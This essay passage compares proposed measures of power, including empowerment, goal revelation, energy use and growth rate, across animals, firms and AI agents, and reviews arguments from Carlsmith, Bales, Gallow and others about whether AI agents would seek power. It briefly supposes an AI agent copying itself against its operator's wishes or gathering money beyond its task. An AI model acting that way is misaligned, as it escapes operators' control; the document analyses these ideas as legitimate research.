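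These results assume that the person always takes the best action for her goal. Individual power can also be calculated from a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. Adding coaches to the list gives the traveller more options and cannot lower her empowerment, but under such a model it could lower her individual power if the longer list confused her enough.

### From attaining goals to having influence

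Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through *goal revelation*, the number of bits an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If people usually get what they want, the observer can usually guess the goal from the outcome, so the outcome must contain information about it.

A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, turns the success rate into a minimum number of bits. Suppose a person has one of N goals, all equally likely, and no outcome satisfies more than one of them. Let *e* be the average chance of failure, and let h(e) be the entropy of an event with that probability. With an exponent of 1 and no discount for delay, the minimum is

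floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e·log₂(N − 1)

If *e* is higher than (N − 1)/N, the failure rate of random guessing, the floor is zero. If the goals are the sixteen towns served by Station A, the floor is 4 − 0.88 − 0.7 × 3.91, or 0.38 bits. Goal revelation at A is 1.2 bits, the same as empowerment.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that these quantities always come in the same order:

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

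Revelation can't exceed empowerment because a person's goal affects the world only through her actions. Heitzig and Potham's result that individual power can exceed empowerment is consistent with this, because the floor is calculated from individual power and is usually much lower. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the derivations, so other mathematicians should check the proofs.

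High individual power therefore guarantees some empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee any individual power. In one of their examples, a person has three steps to attain one of four goals, and a robot decides which of her controls will work. If the robot connects a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives her eight choices. Over three steps there are 8³, or 512, possible sequences, so her empowerment is 9 bits even though she can't attain any of her goals.

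Alternatively, the robot can connect the controls for the goals and freeze the switches. She can then attain any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or do nothing, which makes thirteen possible sequences. Her empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. This is lower than with the useless board, so a robot that maximized her empowerment would give her the useless board, even though with this one she is certain to attain whichever goal she has.

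POWER can produce the same wrong ranking. Suppose we score only the final state and draw each possible final state's value uniformly from 0 to 1. With the board connected, the person can leave the switches in any of 64 arrangements, so POWER is 64/65, or 0.98. With the goal controls connected, there are five possible final states, so POWER is 5/6, or 0.83. If only the four goals have any value, the board's POWER is zero. The ranking depends on what counts as a goal, and both information measures and value measures can count the wrong things.

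Goal revelation has its own weakness, because it can stay high even when a person never gets what she wants. Suppose she has one of two possible goals and attains it 90 percent of the time, whichever it is. Revelation is 0.9 bits and the floor is 0.53. If someone secretly swaps the controls for the two goals and she doesn't adjust, she never attains her goal. An observer who knows about the swap can work out her goal as easily as before, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the floor falls to zero.

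### Fifty thousand random situations

Examples like the switch board show that the measures can disagree. To find out how often they do, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 situations each. In every situation, a person had eight possible actions and five possible outcomes, with randomly drawn probabilities. The five outcomes were also her possible goals. She chose once, taking the action most likely to achieve her goal.

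The measures were compared using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of situations that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Agreement on the best of 50 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | .751 | 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | .619 | 81% | 41.8% |
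| Empowerment and the floor | .581 | 79% | Not reported |

The floor rises whenever individual power does, so the two rank situations in the same order. Individual power has an exponent of 1 here, so .581 is also the correlation between empowerment and POWER when the person wants exactly one of the outcomes. The simulation doesn't include POWER with uniform values, or individual power with the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham recommend.

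The measures agreed on the best of 50 situations about half the time, whereas two unrelated measures would agree only 2 percent of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate this agreement when they describe it as close to a coin flip. When the measures picked different situations, one measure's top choice usually ranked near the top on the other. The situation with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the one with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

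Agreement was lower in larger environments. The correlation between empowerment and revelation fell from .863 with three outcomes and four actions to .700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The correlation between revelation and the floor fell from .693 to .556.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that their set-up favours agreement between the measures. Every outcome is somebody's possible goal, so nothing in it resembles the board of useless switches, and nobody has swapped the controls. Adding useless switches or swapped controls could reduce the relevant correlation to zero. The 50 situations in an environment also share the same five outcomes, so the measures can always be applied to a common list of goals, which doesn't exist for a crab and a supermarket chain.

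## Could energy use or growth rate serve as a common measure?

To compute POWER or empowerment for a crab or a supermarket chain, somebody has to decide what it could do and how finely to divide the results. Energy use and growth seem to avoid these choices. Animals, companies and computers all use energy, and physicists call energy per unit of time "power" and measure it in watts. A growth rate of 5 percent a year also means the same thing for a population of crabs as for a company's sales.

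### The energy that flows through living things

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the biophysicist Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection favours organisms that are good at capturing energy and using it to preserve their kind. An organism that can use untapped energy, such as sunlight falling on bare rock, will spread and increase the total energy flowing through living things. He concluded that selection tends to make this flow as large as the constraints allow.

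Lotka used American farming as an example. The country's yearly food crop could feed about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested two a year, the land could feed twice as many. The flow of energy through people and their food would double, though the fields would hold no more plants at any one time.

Lotka's principle concerns the flow of energy through a whole system. A plant that colonizes bare rock increases that flow, and so may a goat that eats the plant, but we can't infer from the total what either can do to the other. Using more energy isn't always an advantage, either. Lotka wrote that when energy is scarce, the organism that uses it most economically wins. He called his paper preliminary and admitted that nobody had yet worked out what "compatible with the constraints" meant. Bettencourt argues more boldly in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle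 of Evolution* that the idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. But those laws imply only that organisms need energy, not that whichever organism uses the most will win.

It also matters which energy we count. *What did Lotka really say?* argues that he meant only available energy, the part that can do work. In the 1950s the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton narrowed this to *useful* power. They imagined a falling weight pulling up a lighter load at the other end of a rope. If the speed is proportional to the difference between the two weights, a 100-kilogram weight raises a 90-kilogram load slowly and a 10-kilogram load fast. The useful power, load times speed, is the same for both (90 × 10 and 10 × 90). A 50-kilogram load gives the most useful power (50 × 50) but wastes half the energy.

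*Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (Hall and McWhirter, 2023) counts energy as useful if it contributes to survival and reproduction. This makes the theory more plausible but the measure less independent, because we have to know what helps an organism survive and reproduce before we know which energy to count.

The resulting *maximum power principle* is also hard to test. Hall and a colleague's group measured a forest in Puerto Rico and found that net photosynthesis, their measure of useful power, peaked at an intermediate height above sea level, as they had predicted. This shows where the forest grows best, but not whether forests that captured more energy displaced others. Hall and McWhirter report that Odum himself sometimes called the principle extremely difficult, if not impossible, to test directly.

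### From seashells to economies

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij has made the fullest case for treating the history of life as a history of power. In UC Davis' *Geerat Vermeij Discusses New Book*, he defines power as "energy taken up or spent per unit of time" and says that selection relentlessly favours more of it because it gives an organism an immediate advantage over competitors. In the book, *The Evolution of Power* (Princeton University Press, 2023), he treats the modern economy as a continuation of this trend and humanity as the first species to hold a monopoly over the biosphere.

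Vermeij thinks ecosystems literally are economies, which differ from ours mainly in that people can plan, according to a review in American Scientist (2005) of an earlier book of his. He points out that brachiopods, shellfish that need very little food, dominated the ancient seas, and that hungrier and more active molluscs and arthropods later became prominent. The reviewer found the main argument convincing but the book entirely descriptive, with no figures for how much competition, cooperation or trade contributed.

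*Energetics and evolutionary fitness* (Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine, 2025) restates the theory for biologists. It argues from the fossil record that the energy available to life has grown over time, as organisms found new sources and new ways to cooperate. Its opening paragraph, which MindBlog (2025) reproduces in a post of the same title, suggests that models based on power should also predict more in economics than models that assume a fixed supply.

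In a later exchange, however, Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine (2026), in *Reply to Burger et al*, call power a "multidimensional quantity" and list body mass, number of offspring, muscular force, speed and acceleration among its dimensions. Some of these can be combined physically, since force times speed gives a value in watts, but a number of offspring can't be converted into watts. If an oak is powerful because it produces many acorns and a cheetah because it accelerates quickly, comparing their power requires someone to decide how to weigh offspring against acceleration.

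### Equal fitness at very different wattages

The opposing view is that large and small species are about equally fit, however much energy they use. Brown, Hall and Sibly (2018), in *Equal fitness paradigm explained by a trade-off between generation time and energy production rate*, measure fitness by the energy that parents pass on in surviving offspring:

E = G × B × Q × F

G is the generation time in years, B is the new biomass produced each year per gram of body, Q is the energy in a gram of dry biomass, and F is the share of the new biomass that ends up in offspring that survive to breed. In estimates based on data from many hundreds of species, generation time rises with the fourth root of body mass, while production per gram falls by the same factor. The table applies the formulas from these estimates to two organisms, one with 10,000 times the mass of the other.

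| | 1 gram of dry mass | 10 kilograms of dry mass |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use of the whole body | 1 unit | 1,000 units |
| Generation time | 3 years | 30 years |
| New biomass per gram per year | 2.54 g | 0.254 g |
| New biomass per gram per generation | 7.6 g | 7.6 g |
| Part that survives to breed (13 percent) | about 1 g | about 1 g |
| Energy in that part | about 22.4 kJ | about 22.4 kJ |

A larger organism can use a thousand times as much energy as a smaller one, yet both leave about 22.4 kilojoules of surviving offspring per gram of parent. Brown and colleagues use this as evidence against the maximum power principle. They argue that trees and whales are more powerful than bacteria but no fitter, since bacteria evolved earlier and still exist.

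The figure of 22.4 follows largely from assuming a steady population. If a population is neither growing nor shrinking, each parent leaves one surviving replacement, so each gram of parent leaves one gram of offspring, which contains about 22.4 kilojoules. Brown and colleagues say that fitness is equal by definition in this steady state, and they calculated the 13 percent for F by assuming the answer. They also estimated F separately for two organisms and got about 15 percent for a sockeye salmon and 50 percent for a microbe that reproduces by dividing. Using 50 percent in the last steps of the table would give 85 kilojoules instead of 22.4. In a later review, *Universal Rules of Life*, proponents of equal fitness grant that the idea may seem tautological.

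The empirical claim is that species trade off living long against producing fast. Glazier (2026), in *Are All Species Created Equal?*, tested it using lifespans and production rates from the same species, which the original study hadn't done, and found that the trade-off wasn't exact. According to his fitted lines, a mammal 10,000 times as heavy as another leaves only about 43 percent as much surviving offspring per gram over its lifetime, and for birds about 30 percent. Species of the same size also differed about a hundredfold.

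Glazier also objects that a per-generation measure ignores timing. A deer and a deer mouse may each replace themselves once in a lifetime, but the mouse matures much sooner, so mice can multiply much faster when food is plentiful. Vermeij and colleagues dispute the steady-state assumption. They argue that a fixed energy supply, where one species gains only what others lose, exists only locally and briefly, and that it doesn't explain the history of life as a whole.

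I think the critics are right that equal fitness explains little. But even if the argument is a tautology, it creates a problem for measuring power in watts. Species that persist must roughly replace themselves, and they do so at enormously different rates of energy use, so energy use and fitness are different constructs. Vermeij and colleagues could happily accept this, because they would like biology to do without the concept of fitness, which nobody can measure in a fossil. But then watts add another construct to the biological constructs of power instead of uniting them.

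### A smelter, a bank and two copies of one model

Energy use is an even worse guide to the power of firms. A large aluminium smelter can use as much electricity as a city, yet it has little influence over the price of aluminium, which buyers and sellers settle on a world market. A company that owns an essential patent can stop an industry's production while using no more energy than a small office. If the smelter's engineers find a way to use a tenth less electricity, the firm's profits rise, and its influence probably does too.

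It is unclear which energy to count as a firm's. An oil company sells petrol that its customers burn. If we count the energy in that petrol, the company is far more powerful than a bank, but if we count only what its own pumps and refineries use, the gap is much smaller. Neither figure measures how much either firm could raise its prices.

AI agents can use the same amount of energy but differ in power. The two copies of one model may both run on machines that draw 700 watts, although only one copy had the online shop's password. An agent may also use as much energy calculating digits of pi all night as it would moving money. If fifty agents share a machine, its meter gives one reading for all of them, and any rule for dividing that reading among them will be partly arbitrary.

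Agents all need energy, but that doesn't make energy use a common measure of their power. Energy limits what they can do, since an animal that can't feed itself dies and a computer without electricity stops. Writers similarly need paper or a screen, but the amount of paper they use doesn't measure their literary influence.

### Bits per joule

A recent proposal combines energy with empowerment. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, divide an agent's empowerment by the energy its actions are expected to cost:

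empowerment per joule = max I(A;O) / E[c(A)]

As before, the maximum is over all mixtures of actions. c(A) is the energy the actions use, in joules, and E is the average.

Suppose a robot can wait, which uses 1 joule, or push a door, which uses 9 joules and always opens it. If it does each half the time, its actions carry an average of 1 bit and use an average of 5 joules, or 0.2 bits per joule. If it pushes only 18 percent of the time, the averages fall to 0.67 bits and 2.4 joules, but the ratio rises to 0.28, the highest possible for any mix of the two actions.

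If waiting uses no energy, the robot can raise its ratio without limit by pushing more and more rarely, because its energy use falls faster than the information. Takahashi and Hayashi warn about this kind of "free control". They recommend counting all the energy the system uses, including what it draws while idle, and reporting how much empowerment is available at each energy budget instead of relying on one ratio.

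They present the measure as a tool for comparing systems on a fixed benchmark and say its values aren't universal. The researcher has to state which energy counts, and also the horizon and resolution, because any empowerment score depends on them. Physics does suggest a yardstick. At room temperature, the theoretical limit for reusable memory is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, and they think the limit for control is of roughly that order. But real machines are so far below this limit that it can't be used to convert between a robot's score and a crab's. Their only worked example with numbers measures how efficiently a language model learns, so nobody has yet shown what the control measure gives for a real agent.

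The proposal also doesn't settle how to compare two agents on the same hardware. Takahashi and Hayashi deliberately score the connection between an agent and its environment, not the program in control. If two models take turns controlling the same robot arm, the arm's capacity is the same for both, even if one model can barely pick up a cup. Their scores would differ only because of the energy each uses for computing, so the clumsy model could score higher because it is small.

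Efficiency is also not the same as power. A light switch that sends 1 bit using a tenth of a joule gets 10 bits per joule. A power station's control room that can choose among a million outcomes, or about 20 bits, using a billion joules gets almost zero bits per joule.

### One equation for genes and market shares

Growth looks more promising, because biologists and economists already use the same equation for it. Let xᵢ be the share of a population that belongs to type *i*, let fᵢ be that type's growth rate, and let f̄ be the average growth rate, weighted by shares. Then the share changes at the rate

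dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

In the *replicator equation*, the growth rate of a type's share is the type's own growth rate minus that of the whole population. This follows from the definition of a share. If a type grows by 10 percent a year and the whole population by 4 percent, the type's share grows by about 6 percent a year, so a share of 40 percent gains about 2.4 percentage points in a year. The calculation is the same whether the type is a gene variant in a population of mice or a bakery in a town.

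The equation fits anything with a share that changes. It fits the proportion of cars that are white and the proportion of babies called Olivia, so the fact that it fits both genes and firms tells us almost nothing about power. It becomes a theory only when something we can measure separately predicts the growth rates. For Sinervo and Lively's lizards, the mixture of throat colours in the population does this. Economists who study competition as a form of selection usually propose productivity, which is output per worker or per unit of all inputs. They replace the equation with

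dxᵢ/dt = A·xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

where πᵢ is the firm's productivity, π̄ is the average, and A is the strength of selection. If customers quickly abandon inefficient firms, A is large. If they hardly notice, A is close to zero.

### What a tip is worth

Information theory gives a second, more substantive link between biology and money. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, imagined a gambler who receives tips over a noisy telephone line. The bets are at even odds, so a winning stake doubles and a losing one disappears. The tips are right 75 percent of the time.

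If the gambler stakes his whole fortune every time, his average wealth grows by half each round. But that average comes from a few enormously rich outcomes, and after ten rounds he has a 94 percent chance of being bankrupt. Kelly therefore maximized the long-run growth rate. If the gambler stakes a fraction *b* of his money, the average growth per round, measured in doublings, is

0.75·log₂(1 + b) + 0.25·log₂(1 − b)

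This is highest when *b* is one half. Each win then multiplies his money by 1.5 and each loss by 0.5, and in the long run the money grows by 0.19 doublings, or about 14 percent, per round.

Kelly showed that, at fair odds, the growth a tip makes possible equals the information it carries. Here, a tip lowers the gambler's uncertainty about the result from 1 bit to 0.81, so it carries 0.19 bits.

In *The Fitness Value of Information* (2010), Matina Donaldson-Matasci, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann found the same relationship in biology. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and a plant can make seeds that survive only in wet years or only in dry ones. Without a forecast, its best long-run strategy is to make half of each. If an early sign such as autumn rain predicts the year correctly 75 percent of the time, the plant does best to make three-quarters of its seeds for the predicted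 weather. Compared with the even split, it has 1.5 times as many survivors when the sign is right and half as many when it is wrong. These multipliers are the same as the gambler's, so the plant's lineage also gains 0.19 doublings per generation.

In less extreme cases, the number of bits a sign carries about the environment is an upper limit on how much it can add to long-run growth. If seeds of the wrong kind did half as well as the right ones instead of dying, the best strategy would be to follow the sign completely, and the gain would be 0.165 doublings.

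This comes closer to Perrin's work than anything else in the study of power. A theory relates information, measured in bits, to the growth of both money and seeds, so no one has to choose a conversion rate. The same logarithm appears in Pence and Ramsey's formula for fitness because growth is multiplicative there too.

But information in Kelly's theory flows from the world to the gambler, while in empowerment it flows from the agent's actions to the world. The gambler learns about a race he can't influence, and the plant learns about the weather. With perfect tips, the gambler could double his money every round and still have no control over which horse wins. Kelly also assumed that the odds stay the same however much the gambler stakes. That is reasonable for a small bettor, but a firm that keeps growing will eventually change the prices it faces, as the firms in Cournot's model do.

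### Do productive firms grow faster?

If growth followed from some underlying capacity in firms, productivity would be the obvious candidate. In a 2011 survey, Chad Syverson reported that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. If selection is strong, the less productive plant should shrink quickly.

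Selection appears to be much weaker than that. *Corporate Performances and Market Selection* (2010), by Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues, compared French and Italian manufacturers. More productive firms tended to be more profitable, but neither productivity nor profitability predicted growth well. Relative productivity accounted for only a few percent of the variance in growth rates, while lasting, unidentified differences between firms accounted for much more. The association between rank and reproduction in female mammals is about as weak.

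A later study of Chinese manufacturers by Xiaodan Yu, Dosi and colleagues (2017) found a stronger relationship. Productivity accounted for 15 to 20 percent of the variance in firms' growth, and profitability directly for less than 5 percent. Most of productivity's share came from changes in a firm's productivity rather than its level relative to other firms. The economists' replicator equation predicts the opposite, because it makes growth depend on a firm's level relative to the average. Growth could also raise productivity, since the same staff and machines are busy for more of the day when orders increase.

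Prices also distort measures of productivity, which researchers usually calculate from revenue. A firm that can charge more looks more productive even if it makes nothing extra. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied products such as concrete and ice, for which they could count physical output. They concluded that markets select for profitable firms, which are not always the technically efficient ones. A firm may survive because its production costs are low or because it has market power, meaning that its customers have nowhere else to go.

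The strength of selection isn't constant either. Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) found that the growth of American businesses has become less responsive to their productivity since the 1980s. So A in the economists' equation is a property of a particular economy at a particular time rather than a universal constant.

### Copies, computing time or income

For an AI agent, we would first have to decide what is growing. Suppose a company replaces a customer-service agent with a new version that needs less computing time per copy. The company then runs more copies and lowers the price of each.

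| What we count | Before | After | Growth in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Computing time per day | 1,000 hours | 800 hours | −0.32 |
| Income per day | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0 |

An AI agent may have doubled, shrunk or stayed the same, depending on whether we count its copies, its income or its computing time. Under the theory of selection, biologists count offspring because offspring inherit their parents' traits. That suggests counting an agent's copies, since a copy inherits everything. But the company running the agent decides how many copies to run, and it can delete half of them when demand is low. The agent's income also belongs to the company. Computing time is perhaps the best measure for an agent that can rent machines for itself, although an agent that learned to do the same work with less computing time would appear to be shrinking.

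A count of copies can be a misleading measure of power, as farm animals show. There are billions of chickens because people breed them, and their numbers give them no power over farmers. Brown and colleagues note that factory-farmed turkeys, chickens, pigs and fish convert a third to a half of their energy intake into biomass, compared with at most a fifth for wild animals. Breeders achieved this by sacrificing traits that help animals survive in the wild, so animals that do very well by growth rate are less able to look after themselves than their ancestors were. An AI agent that spreads because customers like it could be in the same position. Its growth rate wouldn't distinguish it from an agent that copies itself against its operator's wishes, which would be in a very different position.

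### How the candidates do on the four tests

| | Definition independent of any one method | A theory connects it with what we observe | One unit | Methods could have disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per unit of time | Yes | Not with fights won, prices or access | Watts | Yes about energy, but not about power |
| Empowerment per joule | Only after fixing boundary, horizon and resolution | Not with fights won or prices | Bits per joule, within one benchmark | Nobody has yet compared methods on a real agent |
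| Long-run growth | Yes, after choosing what to count | With information, and weakly with productivity | Doublings per year | Yes, and different counts do disagree |

Energy use does well on the tests that concern measurement. A biologist can estimate an animal's energy use from its food or from the oxygen it breathes, and she would expect the two figures to roughly agree. If they differed greatly, she would look for a mistake. Agreement would confirm that both methods measure energy, but to confirm that they also measure power, she would need a theory that predicts from the animal's energy use how often it wins fights. An economist would likewise need a theory that predicts a firm's margin from its energy use. If they count only "useful" energy and decide what was useful after seeing who won, no result can count against them.

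Growth rate is the best of the three candidates on the second test, because Kelly's theory makes exact predictions that could be wrong. It also doesn't require converting crabs into dollars, since a doubling is the same proportional change in any unit. The comparison still depends on the choice of time unit, as the deer and the deer mouse show, and on the choice of what to count.

The main defect of growth rate as a measure of power is that it measures change, and an agent can have power while nothing changes. A window cleaner who goes from one customer to two in a year has a higher growth rate than a monopolist in a market that has stopped growing.

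## If there is no common quantity, is there a common role?

Neither watts nor growth rates measure power in all three fields, but the argument from organisms and firms to AI agents requires only that power play the same role in each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents an influential version of the argument that starts from such a role. Carlsmith hypothesizes that intelligent agents that plan strategically will, by default, have reasons to gain and keep power, because power will help them pursue their objectives.

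Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adopts Carlsmith's definition of power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Money qualifies because people can spend it on almost anything, and so do technologies with many uses, such as computers and power stations. The definition doesn't specify a unit or a substance, so money and muscle could both count as power without having anything else in common.

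### Locks and jade

Philosophers call a group of things a *functional kind* if they belong together because of what they do, whatever they are made of. A padlock on a shed and the password to an email account are both locks because they let some people in and keep others out, even though one is made of steel and the other of characters. When different things can fill the same role like this, philosophers call it *multiple realization*. Hilary Putnam made the idea well known in the 1960s by arguing that a person and an octopus could both be in pain although their brains are very different.

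Someone who has studied only padlocks already knows a few things about passwords, such as that anyone who copies the key can get in and an owner who loses it can't. These facts follow from what a lock is for. But bolt cutters work on padlocks because of what padlocks are made of, so they don't work on passwords. We also can't say whether a given padlock is stronger than a given password, because padlocks resist force and passwords resist guessing.

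The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used jade to illustrate a problem with generalizing across a kind like this. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade and all of them are jadeite, she has learned very little about nephrite. Similarly, even if animals' strength and AI agents' computing time both count as power, observations of animals are evidence about AI agents only if the animals behave as they do *because* power is useful for many objectives.

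### Which measures fit the role

Fitness doesn't fill the role of a means to varied goals. A Pacific salmon dies after spawning, so it leaves many offspring but can't pursue any other goal. Having more children doesn't help a person sail round the world either. Natural selection favours traits that raise fitness whatever the animal wants, which makes fitness more like a single end than a means. Healthy animals have higher fitness and can also do more of what they want, but in that case health fills the role, and fitness is one of the things it helps achieve.

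Resource-holding potential, an animal's ability to win fights, fits better. The same ability can help an animal keep its food, defend a mate or hold a burrow. Antlers, claws and a large group of allies can all provide it, so it is multiply realized even within biology. But it helps only when an animal can get what it needs by fighting. A mussel, which filters its food from passing water, would gain little from it.

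Turner and colleagues mention convergent evolution, in which similar features evolve independently. Birds, bats and insects each evolved flight, so it must be useful in many situations. But in each case flight spread because the animals that could fly left more descendants, so it served the same end in different situations. It is therefore no evidence for the claim about AI agents, which is that power is useful for many different *ends*.

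In the standard economic model, a firm's goal is to make as much profit as possible, so a firm that gathers profit is achieving its goal. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that we would see profitable firms even if managers had no such goal, because firms that keep losing money close. If so, profit resembles fitness, because it determines which firms survive whatever their managers want.

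In the theory of the firm, profit is an end, but it is also a means for those who receive it. Owners can spend their dividends on anything, and the firm can spend the profit it keeps on factories or lobbyists.

Nonprofits would therefore be better evidence than firms. Charities run hospitals, universities and lifeboats, and they can't pay profits to owners, yet many build up large reserves. We would expect roughly this if money were useful for most goals. Alchian's argument weakens the evidence somewhat, because charities without reserves are more likely to have closed.

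The same distinction matters for AI agents. Bales describes a stock-trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. If it gathered a fortune, it would only be doing what it was built to do. An agent that gathered money when its task was to sort photographs would be much better evidence that money is a convergent instrumental goal.

| | Does it help with varied objectives? | For which agents? |
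|---|---|---|
| Fitness | No, it is closer to a single end | – |
| Resource-holding potential | Yes, if fighting can secure what they need | Animals that compete for resources |
| Profit | Not in the standard model, where it is the goal | The owners, who receive it as money |
| Money | Yes | People, organizations and AI agents that can make payments |
| Computing time and passwords | Yes, though a password may open only one thing | AI agents and the people who run them |

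The last row assumes that AI agents have objectives. Thorstad notes that many arguments about power-seeking assume an artificial agent has goals and optimizes for them, which may not be obvious. If an agent has no stable objectives, we can still list what it has access to, but calling that access power in Carlsmith's sense would mean guessing what the access might be for.

### An emperor, a founder and a farmer

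One could also doubt that there is a single role. In *Three Notions of Power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth distinguishes three kinds of power by describing three people.

- Zhu Di was emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs. He had *dominance*, which didn't make him good at getting a favourable exchange.
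- Kevin Systrom co-founded Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. He had *bargaining power*, the ability to get things from others in trade, but few people had to obey him.
- Benjamin Jesty was an English dairy farmer. During a smallpox outbreak in 1774 he deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a milder disease that protected them. Smallpox killed the king of France the same year. Jesty had the power of *getting what he wanted*.

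These notions differ in how they can be measured. Dominance gives a ranking, because if Bob backs down from Alice and Carol backs down from Bob, then Carol usually backs down from Alice too. In a large market, bargaining power is close to a single amount, because everything has a price and each person has a budget. The ability to get what one wants has no such scale. Knowing how to prevent smallpox doesn't help anyone prove a theorem, although Wentworth thinks that skill at problems nobody yet understands might be useful in many fields.

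Bargaining power differs from the ability to get what one wants because people can't buy everything they want. Jesty couldn't buy protection from smallpox because hardly anyone knew how to provide it, and most buyers couldn't have told the real method from the fakes.

Carlsmith's definition covers the emperor's authority and the founder's money, since both help with many objectives. It hardly covers what Jesty knew, which helped with only one. Someone who defends a common role could say that Jesty had a useful skill rather than power. That seems a reasonable use of the word, but then an AI system that could do one extraordinary thing, such as design a vaccine, wouldn't be powerful because of it.

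Wentworth also thinks that humans want dominance more or less for its own sake. He regards it as a simple evolved way for animals of limited intelligence to avoid costly fights, and doubts that more capable agents would rely on it much. If he is right, people compete for rank because they evolved to want it, whether or not it helps with their other goals. Competition for rank among people and baboons would then tell us little about AI agents, just as, in Kim's example, studying one of the two minerals called jade tells us little about the other.

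A commenter on the post thinks Wentworth has this backwards, and that dominance will remain crucial no matter how intelligent agents become, because it underlies defence, law, taxes and public spending. One could extend this argument to the other two kinds of power. Systrom's fortune would have been worth much less without courts to enforce contracts, and Jesty could protect his family only because nobody stopped him.

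Wentworth replies that a government could have a monopoly on violence, use it to enforce contracts and property rights, and otherwise leave people to deal with each other as they like. There would be one layer of dominance with no further hierarchy below it, and people would coordinate day to day mostly through markets.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "dominance". Wentworth uses it to mean a ranking of who submits to whom. A later commenter, apparently the same critic, uses it to mean the use of credible threats. Under that definition, a robber can use a gun to get money and a shopper can use money to get a gun. The commenter concludes that dominance and bargaining power are independent, because an agent can have a lot or a little of both, or trade some of one for the other. This supports Wentworth's distinction more than it undermines it, because having money and being able to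 enforce contracts are different things, even if money is worthless without somebody to enforce contracts.

### Why people may never agree on a definition

Some disagreements about power may continue even after everyone has made their definitions clear. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes calls power an *essentially contested* concept, a term from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who applied it to concepts such as art and democracy. People keep disputing how to use these words because the choice depends partly on their values, so further evidence can't settle it.

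Robert Dahl looked for power in decisions. His formula compares how people act with and without someone's intervention. Lukes quotes the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who wrote that when the leaders of American corporations, government and the military fail to act, this often matters more than the decisions they make. Lukes argued that the most effective power may be shaping what people want so that they never object.

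Suppose a servant willingly obeys his master because he learned from childhood that this is his place. Dahl would find no conflict to measure. Lukes would ask whether obedience is in the servant's real interests, which depends on what we think is good for him. Claassen and Herzog (2021), in *Making Power Explicit*, accept that some forms of power involve notions such as what an agent "would really want", which seem impossible to observe and may sound paternalistic.

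Whether changing what someone wants counts as power matters more in the study of firms and AI than in the study of animals. Nobody thinks a low-ranking baboon eats worse food because it has been persuaded to prefer it. But people do argue about whether advertisers give customers what they want or change what they want, and Bales points out that AI systems might influence civilization by shaping people's beliefs and preferences. Two people could know all the same facts and still disagree about whether such a system has power over its users. Researchers can choose a definition and test claims that use it, but they can't prove that others should use it.

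### Free birthday candles

Carlsmith writes that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to this. If we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course every agent is better off with more of it. But an agent is never worse off with a free birthday candle either, since it can leave the candle in a drawer, and nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will collect birthday candles.

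On this definition, what counts as power also depends on the agent's ends. If we don't know what an AI agent wants, we don't know what would count as power for it. We also have no reason to think that it could gain power only if humanity lost some.

*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post about attempts to prove that agents seek power, also finds circular reasoning here, as Gallow does. It calls one of its author's own earlier results "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable.

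Defining power as having more options avoids the circularity, but power defined this way may not always be useful. Gallow points out that more options take longer to consider, and that people with many more options than their neighbours may attract resentment. Like Thorstad, Gallow separates having power from pursuing it. He says that being a billionaire might help him, but that he would rather spend the time it would take to become one on other things.

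Some people reply that getting rich would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides are small is already making assumptions about what the agent wants.

Gallow then asks what to expect from an agent whose desires we treat as random. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. He stresses that having more options later isn't the same as having more power in any ordinary sense, although one choice may bring both.

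Tarsney replies to the charge of triviality that his simplest notions of power differ from the definition Gallow criticizes, because they rest on the inclusion order, which doesn't depend on an agent's particular ends. He grants that his first results are elementary, but argues that they still have consequences. They cover survival and free information, and they also imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power, which nobody would do for a birthday candle.

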